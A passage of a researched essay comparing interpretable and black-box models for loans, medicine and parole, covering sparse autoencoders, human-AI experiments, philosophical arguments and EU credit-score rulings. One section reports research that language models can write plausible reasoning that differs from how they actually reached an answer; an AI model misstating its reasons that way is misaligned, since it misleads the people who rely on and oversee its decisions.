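| Weight-sparse models | whole circuits for simple tasks | 100–1,000 times the computing |
| Parity bottlenecks | which features enter part of each layer | 8–14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | how concepts add up to each word | concept layer is 4% of parameters, plus some loss of ability |

These penalties are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the penalty grows as people can follow more of the computation. This trade-off is much steeper than any in the loan data. Steerling-8B's developers say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. If the model refused Ben a loan, he could see that a concept such as "late payments" had made the word "refuse" more likely, but not why the network had given that concept such a high score in his case.

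### Analysing a finished model

Rebuilding the most capable models in sparse form would cost too much, so researchers also try to work out what existing models do. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*. The analyst records the long lists of numbers that the model produces at one point inside it for many texts. A second network then learns a much larger set of patterns, so that adding up a few of them nearly reproduces each list. Many of these patterns correspond to recognisable topics. Mack and colleagues cite a report of up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

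A model does not necessarily use the patterns that people recognise in it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which autoencoders found different features when they started from different random numbers. In some tests, random versions did as well as fully trained ones. Guide Labs sells an alternative, so it has reason to stress such failures, but Mack and colleagues raise the same question.

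An analyst can test a particular claim about a model's computation by changing the model's internal signals. Suppose she claims that a certain signal represents the type of quotation mark. She can run the model on a text that opens a quotation with a double mark, replace the signal with the one from a text that opens with a single mark, and see whether the model now closes the quotation with a single mark. If the claim wrongly predicts the effect of such a swap, it does not correctly describe the model's computation. Seet and colleagues describe a formal version of this test.

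Gao and colleagues did something close to this with an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate signals between the two. When they changed the quotation signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. The same procedure worked less well in a second task. They call these results preliminary, and both concern tiny decisions in a four-layer model.

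Coverage is much poorer for larger models. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers who built circuits from autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Others have traced circuits in commercial models, but their method doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier words these models attend to, and it gives clear results only for one prompt at a time. Such an analysis can show that a model has a particular mechanism, but it can't yet give an applicant the complete calculation behind a refusal, which a points table provides.

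### The model's written reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Unlike a SHAP figure, this text seems to need no interpretation. If the model writes "The applicant missed a payment and has a new job, so I recommend refusal", Ben can understand it and dispute any part of it.

Standard training doesn't tie a language model's stated reasons to the process that produces its answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, citing research from 2023 to 2025, points out that a model can write a plausible argument and reach its conclusion for entirely different reasons. This shows that stated reasons can be false, but it doesn't establish how often they are. Fluency doesn't show whether they are true either. In the earlier test, a language model's descriptions became less accurate but stayed just as fluent.

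Written reasoning is nevertheless more plausibly part of the computation than most explanations added afterwards, because a model that writes from left to right uses its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. Someone can test whether those words affected a recommendation by changing "missed a payment" to "never missed a payment" halfway through the reasoning and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the real reason for the recommendation was probably something else.

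The bank could also change Ben's file instead of the text, for example by submitting the same application under a woman's name. Suppose the model's written reasoning for refusing Ben cited only the missed payment. If the model now recommends approval, that reasoning left out the fact that decided the case. The bank would have to run the application several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Ben can't run these tests himself, so he has to take the written reasoning on trust, as he would a SHAP figure.

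### Language models in medical and lending decisions

Rudin has doubts about using ChatGPT in medicine because it gives wrong answers with confidence. She also told HealthExec that several medical models had gone wrong after approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that because they were black boxes, nobody really knows why. Investigators can sometimes find the cause of such a failure, as they did with the word "portable", but they have no guarantee of finding it.

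A bank has little reason to give a language model the four facts in Ben's points table, because simple models already work well on such data. A language model is more useful when the information is in prose, such as a letter from Ben explaining that he was in hospital when he missed the payment.

Even then, the decision could still come from the points table. The model would fill in the table from the documents and quote the sentence behind each entry, and a loan officer could compare the quotations with the originals. Rudin's team did something similar in New York when it turned free-text trouble tickets into data about manholes. Rudin would allow exceptions to her ban where "humans can easily check the result", and a quoted sentence is much easier to check than a recommendation. Entries that can only be yes or no also leave little room for concept leakage.

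The officer would still have to read the whole letter now and then, because checking the quotations reveals what the model misread but not what it left out.

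## Do people decide better when they can see how a model works?

A loan officer can check a quoted sentence against Ben's letter in seconds, but checking how a model reached its result takes longer. The case for transparency assumes that people will do this and draw the right conclusions. Experiments have mostly failed to confirm that assumption, though some developers have found dangerous errors in their models by examining how they work.

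Part of the difficulty is that studies measure different things. For a loan officer who works with the points table, there are at least four:

- *Understanding.* She can work out that the table will give Ben 4 points.
- *Trust.* She says she has confidence in the table, or she follows its recommendations. People don't always do both.
- *Catching errors.* She notices when the table gives a bad result, for example because Ben missed his payment while he was in hospital.
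- *Deciding well.* Over many applicants, she accepts more people who repay and refuses more who default.

More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. An explanation that makes the officer more confident in every recommendation, right or wrong, may leave her decisions no better or make them worse. The experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tests for this by measuring analysts' accuracy, confidence and time separately, with and without explanations.

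### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied all four outcomes in experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some saw the formula's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and with one exception the two formulas gave the same rounded price. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

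In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they were likely to be worth.

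People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even the people who saw none. On a five-point scale, people who saw the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

People who could see the formula stayed closer to the formula's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people with a black box did. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without any model gave lower estimates. The other odd apartment was real, and people who saw the formula again ended up further from the actual price than people with a black box.

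On the ten ordinary apartments, people were more accurate with any model than with none, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. Seeing the simple formula did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high, closer to the US average | yes |
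| 3 | 1,000 | people priced every apartment before hearing about the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved $100,000 of the $400,000 toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.25. The average weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

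Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the formula did harm. People busy reading coefficients may overlook an apartment's unusual features, and people who can predict the model's high price may keep their own estimates close to it. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction. A red message about the unusual number of bathrooms removed most or all of the difference, which supports the first reason. A bank could also show such a warning with a black-box model.

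### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might make better use of explanations because they know the subject. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received a model's predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Both groups read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

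Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% compared with no model. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent this drop. The explanations did contain a clue to the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

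This is strong evidence against relying on explanations to protect doctors from a bad model. It is weaker evidence about transparency, because the explanations marked parts of an image, as a saliency map does, and clinicians had to infer how the model used those parts. They might have noticed the problem more easily in a points table that gave 3 points towards pneumonia for being over 80, but the study didn't test one.

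Explanations may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. With the maps, they got about seven more readings right out of 875, which could be chance. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may have contributed.

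### Averages over many experiments

Reviews that pool many experiments express results as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 percentage points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses 106 experiments to examine the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats this analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers.

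| Comparison | Review | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI prediction with explanation, against no help | Haag | 0.52 |
| AI prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | Haag | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | Haag | 0.05, could be chance |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 |
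| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction. The second row draws on 7,706 participants, so a large average benefit from explanations is unlikely. The effect was also largest, at 0.28, in the studies with the weakest methods. Haag found no significant difference among lists of each feature's contribution, counterfactuals, and examples of similar cases. These are the explanations people usually add to black boxes, so the average is weak evidence about models whose whole calculation is visible.

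The last two rows suggest that people often override good advice or follow bad advice, which is the problem transparency is supposed to reduce. The comparison is a hard test, since a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its model will do better. MIT Sloan reports that in the 2024 review, combinations of people and AI were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI.

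One result in the 2026 review favours explanations. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research, because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. Another limitation is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

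### The model that learned asthma was safe

The best-known case for models with visible workings comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of data, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

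The team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a conference talk. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that those with asthma have a 5% risk of death with intensive care but a 20% risk at home. A model trained on the hospital records would predict a 5% risk for the asthma patients. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home the asthma patients, and their risk rises to 20%. Test data from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in it also received intensive care. Predicting a lower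 risk for them would make the model look more accurate on that data.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why the project gave up the neural network. The team knew several ways to correct what the network had learned about asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. It might have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight by hand.

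Caruana and colleagues then trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had curves for single features and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest. The model again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project's researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. If doctors confirmed this, the team could delete or redraw the curve for the condition.

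The curve for heart rate also looked strange. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and none had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for every normal or unmeasured heart rate.

The case shows that people can find serious problems by reading a model, but it isn't an experiment. Nobody counted the problems the readers missed, or gave a second team the neural network and modern explanation methods. A partial dependence curve might have revealed the asthma pattern too. Deleting asthma and retraining the model may also fix the problem only partly, because a related feature such as wheezing could take over some of asthma's effect.

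People also could not tell from the model alone which patterns were dangerous. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and patients with asthma do die less often. The same model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. The data are the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the model will be used for has to read it.

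### Why developers gain more than users

The apartment experiments and the pneumonia case are compatible because the people examining the models had different tasks. Caruana's team could study each curve at length, consult doctors and change the model, and one correction would protect every later patient. Participants in the apartment experiments had to price one home after another and could change only their own estimates. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, researchers tested a clinical tool and concluded that some health workers would not spend the time needed to understand the model.

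Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues benefited from transparency themselves. They saw from their formula's coefficients that it overvalued bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and chose the odd apartments on that basis. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Yet participants who saw the same $350,000 figure were worse at correcting the flaw than those who didn't.

Their experiments also could not have detected the kind of benefit found in the pneumonia case, where reading the model let the team change its predictions before doctors used them. To isolate the effect of presentation, every group was given practically the same predictions.

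A bank could therefore have analysts and outside experts study the points table before anyone uses it, and design the loan officer's screen separately. The screen might ask for her own judgement first, warn her about unusual applicants, and show the table only if she asks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose all three. They tested the warning directly, and their third experiment gives some support to asking for a judgement first.

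### What the experiments leave out about courts and hospitals

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers and found tasks as artificial as recommending medicines to aliens. Such tasks are easy for lay people to understand and let researchers control what participants know, but the results may not apply to real decisions. Participants in the apartment study received $1 to $2.50, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A judge may use the same score for years, and over that time she could learn its weaknesses or stop checking it.

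Studies that use data about real defendants also simplify the decision. In many of them, participants predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. A judge also has to consider the seriousness of the offence and the harm of detention, so someone who predicts arrests better does not necessarily make better bail decisions.

Medical studies often use written cases, which leave out what a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as changes in the patient's skin. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of written cases with images, but the researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

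These experiments also leave out the person being judged. A hurried loan officer may overlook a mistake in Ben's file, but Ben has a strong reason to check his own four lines of the points table, as a prisoner does to look for typing errors on his COMPAS form. A lawyer can study a published score for days and use what she finds for other clients. Researchers could test this by planting errors in invented loan files, showing each participant a file and score as if they were his own, and comparing how many errors people find with a points table and with a black box.

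## If accuracy and transparency conflict, which should count for more?

An organisation may search carefully for a model that people can understand and still find that a black box predicts better. It then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for transparency. More tests would measure the difference in accuracy more precisely, but they can't determine whether transparency is worth that loss.

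Suppose a hospital is choosing between two alarms for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives. One alarm is a points table that nurses can read, and the other is a neural network. In this invented example, the hospital has tested both on the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had sepsis.

| | Points table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
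| Sepsis cases caught | 70 | 80 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 30 | 20 |
| False alarms | 130 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 86% |

The network makes 20 fewer mistakes than the table, and half of the avoided mistakes are missed cases of sepsis. If early treatment lowers a patient's risk of death from 30% to 20%, catching ten more cases saves about one life. But a two-point lead could consist entirely of avoided false alarms, which would spare some patients unnecessary antibiotics but save no lives. The hospital needs to know which kind of mistake the network avoids before it decides how much the lead matters.

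### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for decades, for example, before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability before accuracy is unwarranted in fields where people don't understand the underlying causes, because patients may be harmed when their diseases go undiagnosed. On this view, the hospital should choose the network.

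The comparison with aspirin has limits. Researchers tested aspirin by giving it to patients and seeing how they fared, but the hospital has only compared its alarms with old records. Aspirin is also the same everywhere, while an alarm's accuracy depends on the patients and on how staff record their data. London's argument therefore supports an opaque alarm that has passed a comparable trial. The argument is also partly about causal explanations, such as why some infections turn into sepsis, whereas the points table only shows how the alarm computes a score. Doctors were able to question the model that treated asthma as protective because they could see what it had learned, even without a theory of pneumonia.

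Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend black boxes by arguing that it is reasonable to believe the results of a process that is usually right. Their standard of reliability requires more than good test scores. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces, which would fail their standard even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. Doctors could partly apply this standard to the sepsis network by checking that each input is a plausible sign of sepsis, but they couldn't check how the network combines the inputs.

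Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) treats interpretability as only a means to other ends. By Buijsman's account, she considers three of these ends and argues that each can do without it:

- *Justified belief.* A doctor who knows that the alarm is reliable has good reason to believe it, whether or not she can see how it works.
- *Preventing discrimination.* The hospital can compare how often the alarm misses sepsis in women and in men without looking inside it.
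- *Combining the model with human judgement.* When the doctor and the alarm disagree, it is enough for her to know which facts the alarm considered.

The argument about discrimination is convincing about detection. The hospital would have to compare those rates for the points table too, since nobody can read them off a formula. The argument about disagreement is weaker. Suppose a patient's pulse is fast because she is in pain after an operation. From a list of inputs, the doctor learns only that the network considered the pulse. With the points table, the doctor can subtract the points for the pulse, as the loan officer could for Ben's missed payment, and see whether the alarm would still have gone off.

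### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

John Zerilli and colleagues object that critics of black boxes apply a double standard. Nobody can look inside a judge's brain, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable, yet courts accept them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should only have to give the kind of reasons people give one another. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly argues that irrelevant features can influence how a scientist classifies her data without her noticing, but her colleagues can still have good grounds to trust her classifications.

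This objection is strongest when the alternative to an opaque alarm is a doctor with no alarm. If doctors on their own missed 40 of the 100 cases, it would be strange to reject a network that missed 20 just because nobody can follow its calculation. But this hospital also has the points table, and the opacity of doctors' minds is no reason to choose the network over a more transparent tool.

Buijsman replies that others can judge a person's explanation when they decide whether to agree, even if the explanation is imperfect. He thinks people probably explain themselves in important matters because doing so leads to better decisions. A doctor can also ask a colleague a further question, or mention a fact the colleague has overlooked. A flaw in the network affects patients in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's blind spot affects only his own patients.

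Petkovic (2022), in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, accepts that people fly without knowing how an autopilot works, but points out that they rely on a trusted agency to certify the aircraft. He thinks high-stakes AI needs independent certification too, and that certifiers should examine both a system's accuracy and how it reaches its results. If he is right, experts need to see how the sepsis alarm works even if patients don't ask.

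### The case for transparency

A model may be less accurate in a hospital than its reported accuracy suggests. *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (Leslie, 2020) describes a review of 31 prediction models from early COVID-19 studies. The reviewers judged the models at high risk of bias, mostly because the studies had used unrepresentative comparison patients, had left out patients whose outcome was not yet known, or had probably fitted their models to quirks of the data. Petkovic cites medical imaging models that had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine, much like the network that relied on the word "portable".

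The sepsis network could have a similar flaw. One of its inputs might be whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. If doctors at the original hospital ordered the test mainly when they already suspected sepsis, the order would predict sepsis very well there. A hospital that orders the test for everyone with a fever would get many false alarms. A nurse who read "blood culture ordered: 4 points" in a table might see the problem before anyone switched the alarm on.

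The hospital could also find the problem by running both alarms silently on its own patients for a few months. It should test the points table too, since a visible formula can also fail in a new place. However, a test on 1,000 patients may be too small to confirm a lead of two points. Local testing is the better protection against a false accuracy figure, and visible workings help staff guess what to test for.

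Even a real lead in accuracy may not benefit patients, because nurses and doctors decide what to do when the alarm sounds. This is Buijsman's main argument against people who care only about outcomes. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those with one that was 75% accurate. The hospital therefore can't assume that a two-point lead will improve decisions, since even a ten-point lead can make them worse.

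These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that transparency would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He relies instead on a few studies in which explanations made an AI's answer easier to check. In one, by Nicolas Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who got answers without explanations relied on it more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate. Nurses who can check an alarm's reasons might likewise notice sooner that the alarm has become less accurate, though a chatbot's explanation of a puzzle is very different from a points table.

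Other philosophers defend transparency even if it doesn't improve outcomes. Buijsman reports that Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's need to speak up for themselves. They have to know how a system decides so they can plan for its decisions and challenge its mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that people who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations, and that good results alone don't make this power legitimate. Buijsman adds that people need more than accuracy figures and a list of the data to challenge a decision, since they may accept all the facts and still object to how the system combined them.

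This claim is much stronger for Ben's loan than for the sepsis alarm. Ben may want to argue that a missed payment should count for less, and he can change some of the facts before he applies again. His interests also differ from the bank's. A patient with sepsis can't plan for a better score, has no time to dispute one, and, like the hospital, wants the right treatment quickly. If the right to contest decisions were the only reason for transparency, the hospital could choose the network.

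The hospital still has to account for its mistakes. Suppose the alarm doesn't go off and a patient dies. With the points table, investigators can see whether a nurse entered the wrong blood pressure or whether the table gives too few points for confusion. With the network, they can correct the blood pressure and run it again, but if the data were right, they may never learn why the alarm didn't go off. Finding the cause can also improve outcomes. If the hospital corrects the table and catches ten more sepsis cases the next year, the network no longer has a lead.

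Hatherley (2023) argues in *Data over dialogue* that machine learning in medicine is likely to weaken trust, empathy and understanding between doctors and patients, a harm that accuracy figures don't measure. His argument applies to medical machine learning in general, so it gives the hospital a reason to be careful with either alarm.

### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman doesn't conclude that hospitals should ban opaque systems. He writes that nobody can yet explain AI systems properly, so a strict requirement would keep AI out of high-risk settings altogether. That is true of neural networks but not of points tables, which a strict requirement would still allow. His own proposal is that people must be able to explain the final *decision*. He therefore advises against using AI whose output is almost the same as the decision, such as "this patient has sepsis",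 and recommends other roles for it:

| Setting | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty | doctors make the diagnosis from the test results |
| Breast cancer screening | examines every image separately from one radiologist | if either suspects cancer, doctors carry out further tests |
| Health insurance | approves clear claims | an employee decides all other claims without the AI's help |

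In the insurance example, everyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the employee who rejected it. The sepsis example is less reassuring because, if the system doesn't suggest the one test that would have revealed the infection, the doctor can still explain her diagnosis fully from the tests she saw, and nobody may notice the missing one. Buijsman notes that this design assumes doctors remain good at choosing tests themselves. He also concedes that if an opaque system does lead to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

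*Justifiability and AI* (2026) gives less weight to explaining the model, concluding that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The paper distinguishes *motivating* reasons, which led to a decision, from *normative* reasons, which make the decision right. An effective explanation must give motivating reasons, and the paper argues that explanations of black boxes can't do this. A justification needs only normative reasons.

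Suppose the network raises an alarm because of an obscure pattern in the timing of laboratory tests, and a second program writes that the patient has a urinary infection and that her blood pressure is falling. The doctor can check both facts and treat the patient, regardless of what triggered the alarm. This may help the patient more than showing the doctor the network's calculation would, because models often use stand-ins for what matters. A doctor who reads "Ward 6: 2 points" learns little about whether this patient has sepsis.

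But the second program would also produce an argument when the alarm was wrong. Supporters can reply that a case for a wrong decision usually contains a false fact or a bad inference, which an expert can catch. The experiment with the biased diagnostic model casts some doubt on this, because clinicians missed similar clues in its explanations. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) agrees that black boxes can't give reasons the way people do, and warns that treating explanations of these models as reasons may lead users to rely on the models too much. A fluent justification could have the same effect.

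Justifications are also less useful to Ben. The bank could tell him his debts are too high, which is a good reason to refuse a loan, even though the network refused him mainly because of his new job. He might pay off the debts, apply again and be refused again. The bank can prevent this by having its loan officer decide only on the stated reasons, but then it loses any accuracy that comes from patterns the officer can't put into words.

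For the sepsis alarm, the case for accuracy is stronger if a trial shows that patients do better when staff use the network. Until then, the network's two-point lead is only a result on old records, and the hospital has good reason to use the table, which its staff can check and correct. For loans and parole, the applicant or prisoner has a separate claim to see and dispute the reasoning, so a two-point lead would need to bring a much clearer benefit.

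### What people choose

People tend to prefer transparency when they give up nothing for it. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) analysed ratings from 320 people recruited online, who each read about one AI that helped plan meals and another that helped set a prison sentence. The descriptions varied at random in six other respects, including whether someone who examined the model could understand its decisions. On a scale from 1 to 4, average trust was 2.4 with an interpretable model and 2.1 with a black box. The difference was not significantly larger for prison sentences than for meals. Information about how developers had trained and tested the model raised trust from 2.0 to 2.4, so it mattered at least as much as interpretability.

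Ashoori and Weisz conclude that Rudin's advice to use interpretable models should extend to low-stakes decisions. Their results show that such models reassure people, but not that people should rely on them. The descriptions in their study also never said that the interpretable model was less accurate, so nobody had to choose between accuracy and transparency.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) made people choose between accuracy and transparency in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each was explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made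 the decision and AI that only gave advice.

The researchers then replaced "explainable" with "understandable" and asked representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons. The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, again above the midpoint, and people still cared more when the stakes were high. The wording therefore seems to matter little, though the researchers also changed the answer scale.

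People's answers changed much more when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy. They had rated interpretability as most important when stakes were high or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. But those were also the conditions in which they prioritized accuracy once they had to choose. Asking people only whether explanations are important will therefore overstate how much accuracy they would give up for them.

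van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people met in Manchester and Coventry for five days each. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted for one of three systems in each case. The table adds up the votes of both juries.

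| Use | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes alone can't explain this pattern, since a prison sentence and a stroke are both serious. Jurors argued for accuracy because it could save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where winners need to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors argued for explanations because people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and staff could find and correct biases. These benefits matter more to a rejected job applicant than to someone who has just had a stroke.

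The sepsis alarm most resembles the stroke case, but the jurors' options ranged from worse than a human expert to better than one, a wider gap than that between 84% and 86%. The organisers had picked the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems. Like Hinton's question about the surgeon, the vote offered no system that was both the most accurate and fully explained. With only 36 jurors, chance matters too. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one.

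The votes are good evidence against assuming that patients want explanations no matter how much accuracy they lose. They are weaker evidence about which system a hospital should buy, because the jurors had to accept accuracy figures that a hospital would have to check. Buijsman cites legal philosophers who hold that a just procedure must take seriously whether people perceive it as just, which gives public opinion some weight of its own. But a prisoner's claim to an explanation when a parole board turns him down doesn't depend on how many other people would want one in his place.

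## What does the law require to be revealed?

A borrower or prisoner can insist on an explanation only if the law gives him a right to one. The EU and the United States both give that right to borrowers who are refused loans. But most of these laws require only reasons, which a bank can often supply for a black box's decision with a post-hoc explanation.

### Who has to explain a credit score in Europe

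Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These articles seemed to leave a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. A German court saw that SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, because the lender had made the decision, and that the lender couldn't explain it, because SCHUFA had done the calculation.

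The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed the gap by ruling that a score is itself a decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender does. According to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

If Ben lived in the EU and his bank refused nearly everyone with an External Risk Estimate of 33, the ruling would let him ask the agency that calculated the estimate to explain it, which neither of the FICO contest's interpretable models did. He would have a weaker case if loan officers often overruled the estimate. Prisoners can't rely on these articles in parole cases, because a separate EU directive covers data in criminal justice.

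### What counts as an explanation

Rudin objected that the GDPR seemed to require only an explanation, which might not have to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) partly answers this objection. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

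An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what the agency should have to show her:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For Ben, this would mean the points table with his own entries filled in. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was true.

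The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but a company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculation is complicated. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to say how far different data would have changed the result.

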